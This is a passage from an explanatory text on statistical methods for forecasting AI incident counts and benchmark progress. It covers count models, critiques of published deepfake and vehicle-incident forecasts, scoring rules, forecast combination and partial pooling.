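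The California date and the first European one have already passed, so any break they caused should be in the data by now. The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a week before then an amendment postponed them to two later dates, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into regulated products. The duty to report in Article 73 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so in practice it is postponed too. A forecaster who had fixed a break at August 2026 would now have to move it at least 16 months later.

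The break will appear first in the regulators' counts. California keeps individual reports confidential and plans to release only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. The break will appear in a database built on news stories only if the reports lead to coverage, so the forecaster should keep the official and media series separate.

When a law starts requiring incident reports, the forecaster can keep a single series and multiply the expected count by a factor g from the law's start date onwards. Since the date is known, only g has to be estimated from the data. The estimate is unreliable if use or risk changes at the same time, but incidents outside the law's scope can serve as a comparison. Suppose reports of covered incidents rise from 10 to 30 a month and reports of other incidents rise from 20 to 24. If both would have grown by 20% without the law, the law multiplied reporting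 of covered incidents by 3/1.2, or 2.5. This comparison isn't available before the law starts, so a forecast made then that extends past the start date should show results for several values of g.

The deadlines also shorten the delays. If 90% of incidents now arrive within a month instead of 50%, a nowcast that still divides by 50% will be 80% too high. The forecaster would then see a false surge in harm just after the law took effect, on top of the real jump in reporting. To avoid this, the forecaster needs to re-estimate F from incidents that occurred under the new rules.

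## Choosing a model for incident counts

Monthly incident counts are small whole numbers, even after a forecaster has merged duplicate reports and corrected for late ones. They cannot fall below zero, and their random variation grows with their level, so the curves used for capability scores suit them badly. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), other safety-critical fields routinely forecast incidents, while analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. *A Review of Incident Prediction, Resource Allocation, and Dispatch Models* (Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers first predicted road accidents using linear regression with normal errors, then moved to Poisson regression because linear models handled sporadic counts poorly.

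### Poisson and negative binomial regression

A count follows a Poisson distribution if there are many independent opportunities for an incident, such as car journeys, and each has a small chance of causing one. If the expected count is λ, the probability of exactly y incidents is

P(y) = λ^y · e^(−λ) / y!

Poisson regression lets λ change over time and can include the exposure offset from the previous section. It has only two parameters, for the level and the growth rate, because the variance equals the mean. With the offset, though, the forecaster must also forecast future exposure, and a 20% error in miles driven becomes a 20% error in expected incidents.

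The precision of a growth estimate depends on the number of incidents as well as the length of the series. If N incidents are spread evenly over T years, the standard error of the yearly growth rate is about √12 / (T√N). With four years of data, estimating growth to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 300 incidents. The vehicle series has only 75 incidents but covers almost eleven years, so the same formula gives a margin of about 7 points.

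The negative binomial distribution allows the Poisson rate to vary randomly from month to month, for example because a new tool raises it for a while. The variance is then λ + αλ², where the dispersion α is one more parameter to estimate. With 30 months of data, the estimated variance is uncertain by about 50% either way, so estimating α takes several years of monthly counts. The table shows how much α matters when the expected count is 8.8 a month.

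| Distribution | Standard deviation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 3.0 | 4 to 15 |
| Negative binomial, α = 0.5 | 6.9 | 0 to 26 |
| Negative binomial, α = 1.5 | 11.2 | 0 to 40 |

Abraham and colleagues used α = 1.5 for the deepfake series, although 0.5 fitted better (log-likelihood −151.2, against −163.5 for 1.5). Since 0.5 was the lowest value they searched, an even lower one might fit better still. They wanted to keep enough variation in the residuals for PELT to find breaks, and they report that values of α below 1 push the Pearson dispersion ratio towards zero. This ratio compares the squared residuals with the variance the model predicts. But in their own results it is 1.85 for the Poisson model, where α is zero, and 0.48 at α = 1.5, which contradicts their explanation. A ratio of 0.48 means the model predicts about twice the variance in the data. Their date for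 the break in deepfake risk was robust to changes in α, but a forecast with α = 1.5 would have a far wider interval than the data justify.

### Persistence, empty months and chain reactions

Count autoregression suits series in which a busy month tends to follow another busy month. The expected count depends on the last count and the last expected count:

λₜ = c + p · yₜ₋₁ + q · λₜ₋₁

If p + q is below 1, the series returns to a long-run mean of c / (1 − p − q). With c = 1.6, p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, that mean is 8. If a month brings 20 incidents instead of the expected 8, the forecast is 11.6 for the next month, 10.9 for the month after that, and 8.3 for the same month a year later. Estimating a month-to-month correlation to within 0.2 takes about 100 months of data. Before estimating it, the forecaster must account for any breaks in the series, because a lasting jump in the level looks like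 strong persistence.

A zero-inflated model adds a probability π that a month has no incidents for some separate reason, such as a pause in testing. The chance of an empty month is then π + (1 − π)e^(−λ). Many zeros alone do not justify this parameter. The vehicle series has 73 empty months out of 128, but a plain Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.6 incidents a month predicts about 70. The number of empty months varies by about 3 either way by chance, so even ten years of data at this rate could not reliably reveal a π below 0.3.

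A zero-inflated model could give badly misleading forecasts for the deepfake series. Monthly incidents averaged 0.2 to 0.3 before March 2022, which implies about 47 empty months, while a Poisson distribution with the whole series' mean of 2.9 predicts only 6. Without a term for the March 2022 break, the estimate of π would rise to account for the difference, and the model would predict many empty months in the future too.

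In a self-exciting or Hawkes process, each incident temporarily raises the chance of another. Seismologists use such models for aftershocks, and copycat fraud could work in a similar way. The rate at time t is

λ(t) = μ + n · Σ β · e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where the sum covers all earlier incidents, at times tᵢ. The parameters are the background rate μ, the average number n of incidents that each one directly triggers, and the speed β at which the effect fades. If n is 0.5, each background incident leads to two incidents in total, including itself. Over long periods, the variance is 1 / (1 − n)² times the mean, or four times in this example. With 100 monthly counts, sampling error in that ratio hides any n below about 0.14, even if the background rate is constant. Estimating β as well requires exact dates and usually several hundred incidents.

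Abraham and colleagues tried zero-inflated and Hawkes models but adopted neither. They found the data too sparse to estimate a Hawkes process reliably. Atherton (2026) describes clusters that come from the editors' research, and these would also distort the estimate because they can look like incidents triggering other incidents.

### Three forecasts of deepfake incidents

Abraham and colleagues forecast deepfake incidents for the twelve months after September 2025 with three models, none of which was designed for counts. The published intervals are labelled 95%, and the next column gives the 95% interval for a Poisson count whose mean is known exactly.

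| Model | Incidents per month | Published interval | Poisson interval | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | 4 to 15 | 106 |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | 9 to 25 | 197 |
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 | 31 |

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models predict a series from its own past values and past forecast errors. This version predicts each month's change and has no trend term, so its forecast soon becomes flat at a weighted average of recent counts. The forecast of 8.8 incidents a month lies between the average since March 2022 (6.5) and the average from February to September 2025 (13.2). In this model, therefore, part of a surge disappears quickly and the rest lasts. The equation would give a flat forecast whether or not the harm had stabilised, so the forecast is not evidence of the stabilisation that the paper infers from it.

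Prophet, an open-source forecasting tool, fits a trend made of straight segments and extends the last one, so a recent surge produces a forecast of steady growth. Abraham and colleagues let the trend change slope easily to capture the acceleration of late 2023, so their forecast depends heavily on a short part of the series.

A Gaussian process treats the series as a smooth random curve that returns to a preset average far from the data. The paper attributes the low forecast to this return, and the forecast of 2.6 is close to the average of 2.9 for the whole series, including its five quiet years. But the fitted length scale, which sets how quickly correlation fades over time, is about 24 months. After a year, the correlation with the last value is still e^(−12² / (2 · 24²)) = 0.88. At that correlation, the return to the average is too slow to explain a fall from 13 to below 3, so the fitted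 curve was probably already falling at the end of the data. The correction for late reports can increase the counts for the last four months up to fivefold, so a small error there could change the direction of the curve.

The paper does not test any of the three models on held-back months. It uses AIC to choose among eight ARIMA versions, but this doesn't show whether Prophet or the Gaussian process would do better. The forecast year has ended, and the three models' totals for it are so far apart that the actual count should rule out at least one of them, even with the extra variance of a negative binomial at α = 0.5. Late reports will raise that count for a while.

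### What the ARIMA interval measures

The ARIMA interval of 5 to 12 cannot be a 95% interval for one month's count. Even if the expected count were known to be exactly 8.8, a Poisson count would fall in that range only 83% of the time. The log-likelihood of −247.32 over 102 monthly changes implies a typical one-month error of 2.7 incidents, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 14 and an 80% interval of 5 to 12. The published range may therefore be a mislabeled 80% interval, or it could describe the average level over the year, which varies less than a single month's count, but the paper does not specify which.

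An error of 2.7 is also too small for current conditions because it averages in the quiet years. If the 60 months before March 2022 added almost no error, the typical error since then was about 4.2 incidents, and the 95% interval for the next month runs from about 1 to 17. The interval for twelve months ahead should be wider, because errors accumulate in a model of monthly changes.

The paper's likelihoods show how much a constant error size worsens the fit. The negative binomial regression has a log-likelihood of −163.5, 84 points better than the ARIMA model's. The two likelihoods are roughly comparable because, with a standard deviation of 2.7, the normal density at a whole number is close to the probability of that count. Nearly all the gap comes from the quiet months, when the ARIMA model has a standard deviation of 2.7 incidents around a mean of 0.25. The regression also had an unfair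 advantage because it used each month's own search interest and tool popularity, which a forecaster would not know in advance.

The forecaster can instead model what happens after a surge. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025), in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, forecast sightings of individual software flaws, meaning mentions or exploitation of them. Sightings often jump after a flaw is published and then fade. They propose checking the recent slope, then fitting a logistic curve if sightings are rising and an exponential decay if they are falling. Poisson regression with a time trend continues a surge as exponential growth, and it overestimated later sightings when they fitted it to one flaw's data up to 1 November 2025. They judged the models by looking at plots, so their results are only weak evidence for the rule.

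### Needless differencing in the vehicle series

For vehicle incidents, Abraham and colleagues chose ARIMA(0,1,1), with an AIC of 330.0, over ARIMA(1,0,0), with an AIC of 332.6. These AICs are not comparable because the models are fitted to different data. The middle number is the order of differencing, so the first model is fitted to 127 monthly changes and the second to 128 monthly counts. Each observation adds about 2.6 points to the AIC, so the one extra observation is enough to account for the gap.

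The chosen model is

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = eₜ + θ · eₜ₋₁

where e is the forecast error and the estimate of θ is −0.954. If a series varies independently around a constant level, differencing it produces exactly this equation with θ = −1. The estimate therefore suggests that the series needed no differencing, although a very slowly drifting level would give a similar value.

With θ at −0.954, each new forecast is 95.4% of the old forecast plus 4.6% of the latest count. The February 2025 count, which was 4 after correction for late reports, raised the forecast from about 0.65 to 0.8. The long-term average is about 0.6, although the paper gives it as 0.8.

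The 95% interval for each month runs from −0.9 to 2.5. The paper acknowledges that negative counts are impossible and recommends a count model for probabilities. A normal interval with Poisson variance goes below zero whenever the mean is under 3.8, and cutting it off at zero does not fully solve the problem. If counts are Poisson with a mean of 0.8, the interval still contains 95% of them, but the months it misses all have three or more incidents, and those are the months a regulator most needs to prepare for.

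A longer series would not remove this lower limit, but a very short one makes forecasts worse. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had only 10 to 15 days of data for some flaws, while ARIMA models usually need 50 to 100 observations. Their models sometimes predicted negative counts, and some intervals spanned many orders of magnitude. They found Poisson regression more stable, especially with weekly totals.

In larger series, the lower limit hardly matters. At 400 incidents a month, the Poisson standard deviation is 20, or 5%, and the assumed trend creates far more uncertainty. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) applies exponential smoothing, which gives recent data more weight, to the OECD's monthly counts from January 2018 to October 2024. Its three scenarios for 2030 are a fall below current levels, about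 1,000 a month, and more than 2,500 a month. The paper links these outcomes to the strength of regulation, but smoothing past counts cannot estimate the effect of regulation, and the scenarios have no probabilities.

The monthly count peaked at 844 in early 2024, and Help Net Security reported 435 for the start of 2026. The two figures may not measure the same thing because the OECD changed its classifier, so the lower one may not support the lowest scenario.

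### Scoring count forecasts

When most months have no incidents, average absolute error is lower for a constant forecast of zero than for the correct mean. In the vehicle series, where 57% of months are zero and the mean is 0.62, always forecasting zero gives an average absolute error of 0.62, compared with 0.71 for always forecasting the mean. Percentage errors are undefined in every month with no incidents. *Analyzing count data using a time series model* (2020) therefore recommends scoring the whole predicted distribution instead of a single number.

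*Population counts along elliptical habitat contours* (2015) uses three proper scores for this purpose. One is the ranked probability score, with every whole number as a threshold. The others are

logarithmic score = −ln P(y)

Dawid–Sebastiani score = ((y − m) / s)² + 2 ln s

Here y is the observed count, and m and s are the forecast's mean and standard deviation. Lower values are better. The table gives the logarithmic score for three forecasts with a mean of 8.8.

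| Forecast | If 9 incidents occur | If 20 occur |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| Negative binomial, α = 0.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Negative binomial, α = 1.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The Poisson forecast does best in an ordinary month, but one surge to 20 incidents cancels the advantage it gains over the α = 0.5 forecast in between three and four ordinary months. A test period without a surge would therefore favour intervals that are too narrow.

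The Dawid–Sebastiani score needs only a mean and a standard deviation, so it works for forecasts published as an interval. ARIMA's range of 5 to 12 incidents implies a standard deviation of 1.8 if we treat it as a 95% interval. If a month has 13 incidents, which is close to the recent average, that forecast scores 6.7 (lower is better). With the more realistic standard deviation of 4.2, it scores 3.9.

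A forecaster can also check whether outcomes fall evenly across the predicted distributions. For counts, this check uses a randomised probability integral transform:

u = F(y − 1) + v · (F(y) − F(y − 1))

F(y) is the forecast probability of y or fewer incidents, and v is a random number between 0 and 1. If the forecasts are right, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) prints F(y) as the first term, which must be a mistake because it can make u exceed 1. Biased forecasts usually make the histogram of u slope to one side. A U shape means the predicted distributions are too narrow, as *Comparison of Stochastic Claims Reserving Models in Insurance* (2015) explains. Twelve monthly forecasts are too few for this check, since each of four bars would average only three values, give or take 1.5.

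The same scores work for human forecasts if the question asks for probabilities. Good Judgment Open (2026), a crowd forecasting site, asked how many healthcare-related incidents and hazards the OECD would list for February to May 2026. The same months had 59 in 2024 and 103 in 2025. On the day the question opened, the crowd gave a 72.5% chance to the range from 105 to 134. A Poisson forecast with a mean of 120 gives that range an 83% chance, so the crowd allowed for little uncertainty beyond random noise. The crowd gave only a 2% chance to 165 or more, although a repeat of the previous year's 75% growth would have brought the total to about 180.

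### Rare severe incidents

A forecast of total incidents says little about the worst ones, because minor incidents dominate the total. A separate model multiplies the rate of incidents by the probability that one causes damage above some level x. Cebrian and colleagues keep these two parts apart in a simulation of AI risk reports. Reports arrive as a Poisson process, and their potential damage follows a Pareto distribution:

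P(damage > x) = (k / x)^s

Here k is the smallest possible damage, in arbitrary units, and a lower s makes extreme damage more likely. In the simulation, experts submit 5 reports a month with k = 500 and s = 1.5, ordinary users submit 25 with k = 100 and s = 3, and another 12 are crowdsourced. The chance of damage above 50,000 is then one in a thousand for each expert report and one in 125 million for each user report. Doubling the user reports would raise the total by 60% but barely change the risk of extreme damage.

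That risk depends heavily on s. With s = 1.5, expert reports of damage above 50,000 arrive about once every 17 years, and with s = 2, about once every 167 years. Cebrian and colleagues chose their values to resemble earlier studies qualitatively, so these figures illustrate the method and are not estimates of real danger.

Weighting incidents by severity and forecasting the weighted total does not avoid the problem. Abraham and colleagues gave vehicle incidents weights of 1, 3, 10 or 50 and found that the weighted total rose by 0.011 a month (p = 0.078). No incident received the top weight, not even the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 or the fatal Uber crash of 2018, because the severity ratings came from a field about national security. If those two crashes had received a weight of 50, the trend would have been downward, by about 0.006 a month.

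With so few severe events, the data often support no more than a constant rate per unit of exposure, and even that rate is very uncertain. For example, two events in the 128 months of the vehicle series would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 44 years to two every three years. At constant exposure, the chance of at least one more event in the following year would be between 2% and 49%.

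## Combining forecasts instead of choosing one

A forecaster who cannot tell which candidate is best can average their forecasts. In the earlier series of ten quarterly readings, the true value two years after the last reading is 167.5. The straight line forecasts 156 and the quadratic 187, so their average, 171.5, misses by 4 points instead of 11.5 or 19.5. Li, Li and Kang (2023), in *Forecasting large collections of time series*, give the identity behind this gain:

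squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

In the example, this is 16 = 256 − 240. Averaging helps most when the forecasts lie on opposite sides of the outcome. Six months ahead, both curves were too low at every forecast origin, so the average had a root mean square error of 3.3, between the line's 4.5 and the quadratic's 2.7.

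### The error variance of an average

Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, their errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂², and the correlation between the errors is ρ. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the error of the weighted average has variance

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

w* = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

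With variances of 1 and 1.44 and a correlation of 0.5, w* is 0.68. In practice the forecaster must estimate w* from past errors. The table assumes ten past errors that are independent and normally distributed.

| Method | Weight on the better forecast | Expected error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Better forecast alone | 1 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| Best weights, if known | 0.68 | 0.87 |
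| Best weights, estimated from ten errors | 0.68, give or take 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Weights that ignore the correlation, estimated from ten errors | 0.58, give or take 0.13 | 0.90 |

Knowing the best weights would lower the variance from 0.91 with equal weights to 0.87, but estimating them raises it to 0.98, which is hardly better than using one forecast. Estimating the weights from n past errors multiplies the best variance by 1 + 1/(n − 2), so estimated weights need at least 25 errors to beat equal weights here. Another option is to ignore the correlation between the forecasts' errors and make each weight inversely proportional to the forecast's own error variance. These weights are slightly wrong on average but vary much less from sample to sample.

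The best weights are harder to estimate when there are more candidates. The weights for Epoch AI's eight curves would depend on 36 variances and covariances, but each of its series has only two to four non-overlapping six-month windows.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research in which simple averages of forecasts often beat averages with carefully estimated weights. The economists Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after comparing many weighting schemes. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the best schemes were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data.

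Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to estimation error, as in the table. They support this with simulations and a reanalysis of one of Stock and Watson's studies. They also recommend ignoring the correlations between forecast errors. Their explanation works only if the best weights would be only slightly more accurate than equal weights, which is common when the candidates are about equally good.

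Changes in the process are another cause, because weights that suited the past may not suit the future. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) cites work showing that a simple average can perform best when every candidate is wrong and the data contain breaks. Weights can also be unsuitable when the lead time changes. In the quarterly example, weights estimated from the four six-month errors give all the weight to the quadratic, whose two-year forecast is almost 20 points too high.

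*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues instead that tests can rarely tell two combinations of the same models apart, because errors in fitting the models are much larger than the effect of the weights. Even with known weights, the measured gap between 0.91 and 0.87 would typically reach twice its standard error only after about 365 independent errors. The paper's theory treats the loss of accuracy from estimating weights as negligible in large samples. This is compatible with Smith and Wallis, since that loss is 12.5% with ten errors but only 0.1% with a thousand. Smith and Wallis's explanation matters more for AI series because they are short.

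Unequal weights do help when one candidate is clearly worse. If the second forecast's error variance is 4 instead of 1.44, equal weights give a combined error variance of 1.75, compared with 1.00 for the better forecast alone. The best weight on the worse forecast is then zero, and estimating the weights from only ten errors still gives about 1.13. High correlation between the forecasts' errors also weakens the case for averaging. With the original variances and a correlation of 0.9, equal weights give 1.15, again above 1.00. Growth curves fitted to the same few AI models tend to miss in the same direction, so adding another similar curve improves accuracy little.

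A forecaster can avoid the worst cases without estimating weights. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure that drops candidate forecasts that do worse than a naive benchmark, then drops one from any pair with highly correlated errors. Averaging the remaining forecasts equally is a sensible default for a short series.

### Model averaging and stacking

The information criteria from the section on penalised fit can also supply weights. Each candidate's weight is proportional to exp(−Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between its score and the lowest one. These weights have the same weaknesses as the criterion used to calculate them. In the series of six readings, for example, AIC gives the quadratic 67% of the weight and the line 33%, for a forecast of 147 five steps ahead. AICc gives the line practically all the weight, for a forecast of 140. The observed value was 141.

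Bayesian model averaging takes four steps:

1. Give each candidate a prior weight, and give its parameters a prior distribution.
2. Average the probability density of the observed data over that parameter prior. This average is the candidate's marginal likelihood.
3. Multiply each marginal likelihood by the prior weight and rescale the products to add up to 1.
4. Mix the candidates' predictive distributions using these weights.

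Stacking ignores how probable each candidate is and looks for the mixture that predicts best:

1. Compute the density that each candidate gives to every observation when fitted without it, as for ELPD-LOO.
2. Find the weights, none negative and adding up to 1, that maximise Σ ln(Σ wₖ · pₖ(yᵢ)), where pₖ(yᵢ) is candidate k's density for the left-out observation yᵢ.
3. Refit the candidates to all the data and mix their predictive distributions.

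Model averaging and stacking differ most when no candidate is true. Suppose candidate A gives what actually happens a probability of 0.4 in each quiet month and 0.1 in each busy month, while candidate B does the reverse. If six of ten months are quiet, model averaging with equal priors gives A 94% of the weight. If 60 of a hundred are quiet, it gives A practically all of the weight, although A predicts busy months badly. Stacking gives A two thirds of the weight in both cases, and its mixture predicts better than A alone. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) recommends stacking when no candidate is true, based on simulations and real data.

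Stacking still needs enough data. In the same example, A would get half the weight if five of the ten months were quiet, and all of it if eight were. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) justifies stacking for large samples when the true model is known to lie outside the list. The proof does not cover cases where nobody can specify the true model, as with AI progress.

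When all the candidates fit about equally well, model averaging keeps their weights close to the prior weights, but the weights can also shift with the width of a parameter's prior. Yao and colleagues point out that making an already wide parameter prior ten times wider divides a candidate's marginal likelihood by about ten, although its predictions hardly change. If the linear and quadratic curves through METR's tasks have equal weights, widening the prior for the quadratic's extra parameter tenfold reduces the quadratic's weight from 50% to 9%. This delays the mean date for a time horizon of 125 years by about a year.

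Stacking does not depend on wide priors in this way, but when the fits are nearly identical, its score barely changes with the weights, so a few noisy readings can determine which weights it selects. Using leave-future-out densities avoids rewarding candidates for filling gaps, but Wang and colleagues report that weights chosen to maximise the score of past forecasts did poorly in small samples. When curves are as evenly matched as those fitted to METR's tasks, forecasters still need to use judgement to choose the weights with either method.

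### Evidence from the M competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis organised the M competitions to compare methods on large collections of series. In the first, which was published in 1982 and used 1,001 series, the simple average of the forecasts beat the individual methods. *The M4 Competition* describes the fourth, which compared 61 methods on 100,000 series.

Of the 17 most accurate methods in M4, 12 were combinations, mostly of statistical methods, according to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far-reaching contributions to the theory and practice*. That count would be stronger evidence alongside the share of combinations among all entries. The results for simple combinations are more informative. An equal-weight combination came third on yearly series, which are the most like AI capability series because both have few points and no seasonality.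 The median of four simple models came sixth overall for point forecasts.

*Fast and accurate yearly time series forecasting with forecast combinations* (Shaub, 2020) found that the equal-weight average did well by avoiding poor forecasts, not by beating the best individual models. On a single series, the average is therefore likely to be a safe choice, though one of its components may do better.

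M4 also shows that more elaborate methods can help when many series are available. The most accurate entry was a hybrid of statistical methods and machine learning, and the runner-up learned its weights from the features of many series. Both could draw on the whole collection, but someone with one series of 14 AI models has no such collection to use.

### Averaging numbers and mixing distributions

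The average of several point forecasts depends on whether it is taken on a raw or a logarithmic scale. METR's three doubling times from January imply time horizons of about 250, 1,800 and 28,000 hours after three years. Their arithmetic mean is 10,000 hours, and almost all of it comes from the fastest trend. The geometric mean, 2,300 hours, averages the growth rates, which suits a quantity that grows by doubling. The median is 1,800 hours.

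An average of point forecasts also discards the disagreement between them. A mixture keeps it by giving each whole distribution a weight. If candidate k has mean μₖ, variance σₖ² and weight wₖ, the mixture's mean and variance are

μ = Σ wₖμₖ

variance = Σ wₖσₖ² + Σ wₖ(μₖ − μ)²

The mean of the combined distribution is the average of the point forecasts, but its variance has an extra term for how far apart the candidate forecasts are.

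Abraham and colleagues used three different kinds of time-series model, which gave forecasts of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 deepfake incidents a month. They published the mean, 9.3, without an interval. One of their tables lists the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts as 46.7% of the highest, but the gap calculated from the published forecasts is 84%.

The next table shows what a planner loses by keeping only the mean. It treats each of the three forecasts as the exactly known mean of a Poisson distribution, and the mixture weights the three distributions equally. The planner's team can handle 12 incidents a month.

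| Forecast | 95% interval for one month | Chance of more than 12 | Chance of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, 2.6 | 0 to 6 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| ARIMA, 8.8 | 4 to 15 | 11% | 0.1% |
| Prophet, 16.4 | 9 to 25 | 83% | 22% |
| Mean only, 9.3 | 4 to 16 | 14% | 0.1% |
| Mixture of all three | 1 to 22 | 31% | 7% |

With only the mean, the planner would expect the team to be overloaded in fewer than two months of the year and would treat a month with 20 incidents as nearly impossible. The mixture more than doubles the chance of an overload and gives a month with 20 incidents a chance of about one in 14. More than three quarters of the mixture's variance comes from differences between the models' forecasts.

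Wang and colleagues explain that a mixture can also be too wide, because combining forecasts with different means adds width even when each forecast's interval is already accurate. If the forecasts are overconfident, the extra width can correct for it. Averaging the ends of the intervals gives a narrower result, about 4 to 15 for the deepfake forecasts. This averaging suits forecasters who each hold part of the same information and differ mainly through noise. But the deepfake models make incompatible assumptions about whether the surge will fade, level off or continue, so a mixture represents the uncertainty better.

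### When to keep scenarios separate

The mixture gives a 31% chance of an overload in any one month, but the planner also needs to know how much the number of overloads depends on which model is right. If Prophet is right, the team is overloaded in about ten months out of twelve. If ARIMA is right, it is overloaded in about one, and if the Gaussian process is right, it has little to do. Hiring for the average would leave the team badly short of staff in the first case and mostly idle in the last.

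Abraham and colleagues recommend planning by scenario for this reason. They also warn against treating the two lower forecasts as independent evidence that incidents have stabilised, because one assumes a return to an average and the other assumes a new plateau.

Scenarios are most useful when the candidate forecasts describe lasting conditions that call for different actions and the planner can adjust along the way. The deepfake forecasts imply totals of about 8, 26 and 49 incidents after three months. A planner could start with temporary staff and commit to a larger team only if the count, corrected for late reports, approached 49. A pooled forecast is more useful for a single decision that the planner cannot adjust later, or for many small decisions whose errors cancel out.

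The planner still needs rough probabilities for separate scenarios to judge how much to spend preparing for each. Equal weights are only a convention here, because Abraham and colleagues did not test the three models on held-back data. If the planner gave Prophet a weight of 10% and split the rest evenly between the other two models, the chance of an overload in a given month would fall from 31% to 13%.

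Some forecasts have no meaningful average. In the LessWrong comparison of curves fitted to METR's tasks, the saturating curve almost never reaches a horizon of 125 years, so no mean date exists across the curves. The forecaster can still combine each curve's probability of reaching that horizon by a given date. With weights of 35% on the linear curve, 35% on the quadratic and 30% on the saturating curve, the combined probability passes 50% around the middle of 2032 and levels off near 70%.

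## Learning from other series

Combining forecasts does not help much if they all lack the same information. Four results from a benchmark provide little evidence about its growth rate, whichever curves the forecaster fits and averages. Other series can provide evidence about that growth rate, or about which forecasting method tends to work on similar series.

### Pooling growth rates

A forecaster with results from several benchmarks could estimate a separate growth rate for each, or assume that all of them grow at the same rate. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two, based on a model with two levels:

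bⱼ = βⱼ + error, where the error has standard deviation sⱼ

βⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here bⱼ is the slope estimated from benchmark j alone, βⱼ is its true slope, and sⱼ is the standard error of the estimate. The true slopes vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation τ. The best estimate of each true slope is then

wⱼ · bⱼ + (1 − wⱼ) · μ, with wⱼ = τ² / (τ² + sⱼ²)

This formula moves every slope towards the common mean, and it moves imprecise slopes furthest. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Suppose slopes average 1.5 logits a year with a standard deviation of 0.4, and each quarterly reading has a typical error of 0.3 logits.

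| | Short series | Long series |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 4 | 16 |
| Slope from its own data | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Standard error | 0.54 | 0.065 |
| Weight on its own slope | 36% | 97% |
| Slope after pooling | 1.96 | 1.21 |
| Standard error after pooling | 0.32 | 0.064 |

Pooling hardly changes the slope estimated for the long series, but it changes the short one's a lot. If the short benchmark's score is 30% today, its own slope gives a forecast of 88% a year from now, and the pooled slope gives 75%.

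The forecaster must also estimate μ and τ, and τ is hard to estimate from a few benchmarks. Even if five slopes were known exactly, the standard error of the estimate of τ² would be about 70% of the true value. Halving τ² in the example lowers the short series' pooled slope to 1.78, and doubling it raises the slope to 2.18. With so few benchmarks, the pooled slope therefore depends partly on the forecaster's prior for τ.

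Incident counts need a different version of pooling, because their noise depends on their level. A common choice is to give each type of incident its own Poisson rate, drawn from a gamma distribution with shape A and rate B. The pooled estimate for a type with y incidents in n months is then (A + y) / (B + n). If A and B are both 2, the average type has one incident a month. Suppose a new type has had six incidents in its first three months and an old type has had 200 in 100 months. Both have a raw average of 2 a month, but the pooled estimate is 1.6 for the new type and 1.98 for the old one. The correction is useful for new types of harm, since people tend to start tracking them after an unusual burst of incidents.

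Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the data, the forecaster has no reason to expect one series to grow faster than another. Raw benchmark scores violate this assumption because a benchmark close to its ceiling has a small slope in percentage points even if AI systems are improving as fast as before. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) follows five benchmarks whose best scores rose together from 2020 to 2025 but passed 90% at different times. The forecaster should therefore pool slopes on the logit scale, after correcting for guessing and faulty questions.

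The shrinkage formula also assumes that errors in different series are independent. Results on different benchmarks come from the same few AI models, so one unusually good release can raise all the slopes at once. If the errors in five slopes have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the average of the five slopes is only as precise as the average of 1.5 independent ones. Pooling will then make the common growth rate look much more certain than it is.

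*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) applies a joint Bayesian regression to many benchmarks to identify which properties are associated with saturation. A benchmark's age and the size of its test set had the most consistent effects, while task format had no strong effect. The regression's median AUROC is about 0.98, so it almost always gives a saturated benchmark a higher probability of saturation than an unsaturated one. But forecasters need to predict when a new benchmark will saturate, which is harder than classifying benchmarks by their present state.

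### Filling gaps with other scores

A capability index makes a stronger assumption than partial pooling, namely that one ability drives every benchmark. If the logit of a benchmark score is a(θ − b) and ability θ rises by g points a year, the score's logit rises by a·g a year. The forecaster can estimate g from all the benchmarks and needs the new benchmark's results only to estimate its difficulty b and discrimination a. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) suggests using a shared scale this way to forecast scores on benchmarks that few AI models have taken. It also reports that a forecast of ability made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. Adding benchmarks cannot prevent such an error when the growth rate of ability changes.

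Describing each AI model by a single ability may not be quite enough. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 published scores of 84 AI models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two factors explained more than 90% of the variation in scores on the benchmarks that groups of AI models had in common. Their method, BenchPress, estimates two numbers for each AI model and two for each benchmark, then combines them to predict the logit of every missing score.

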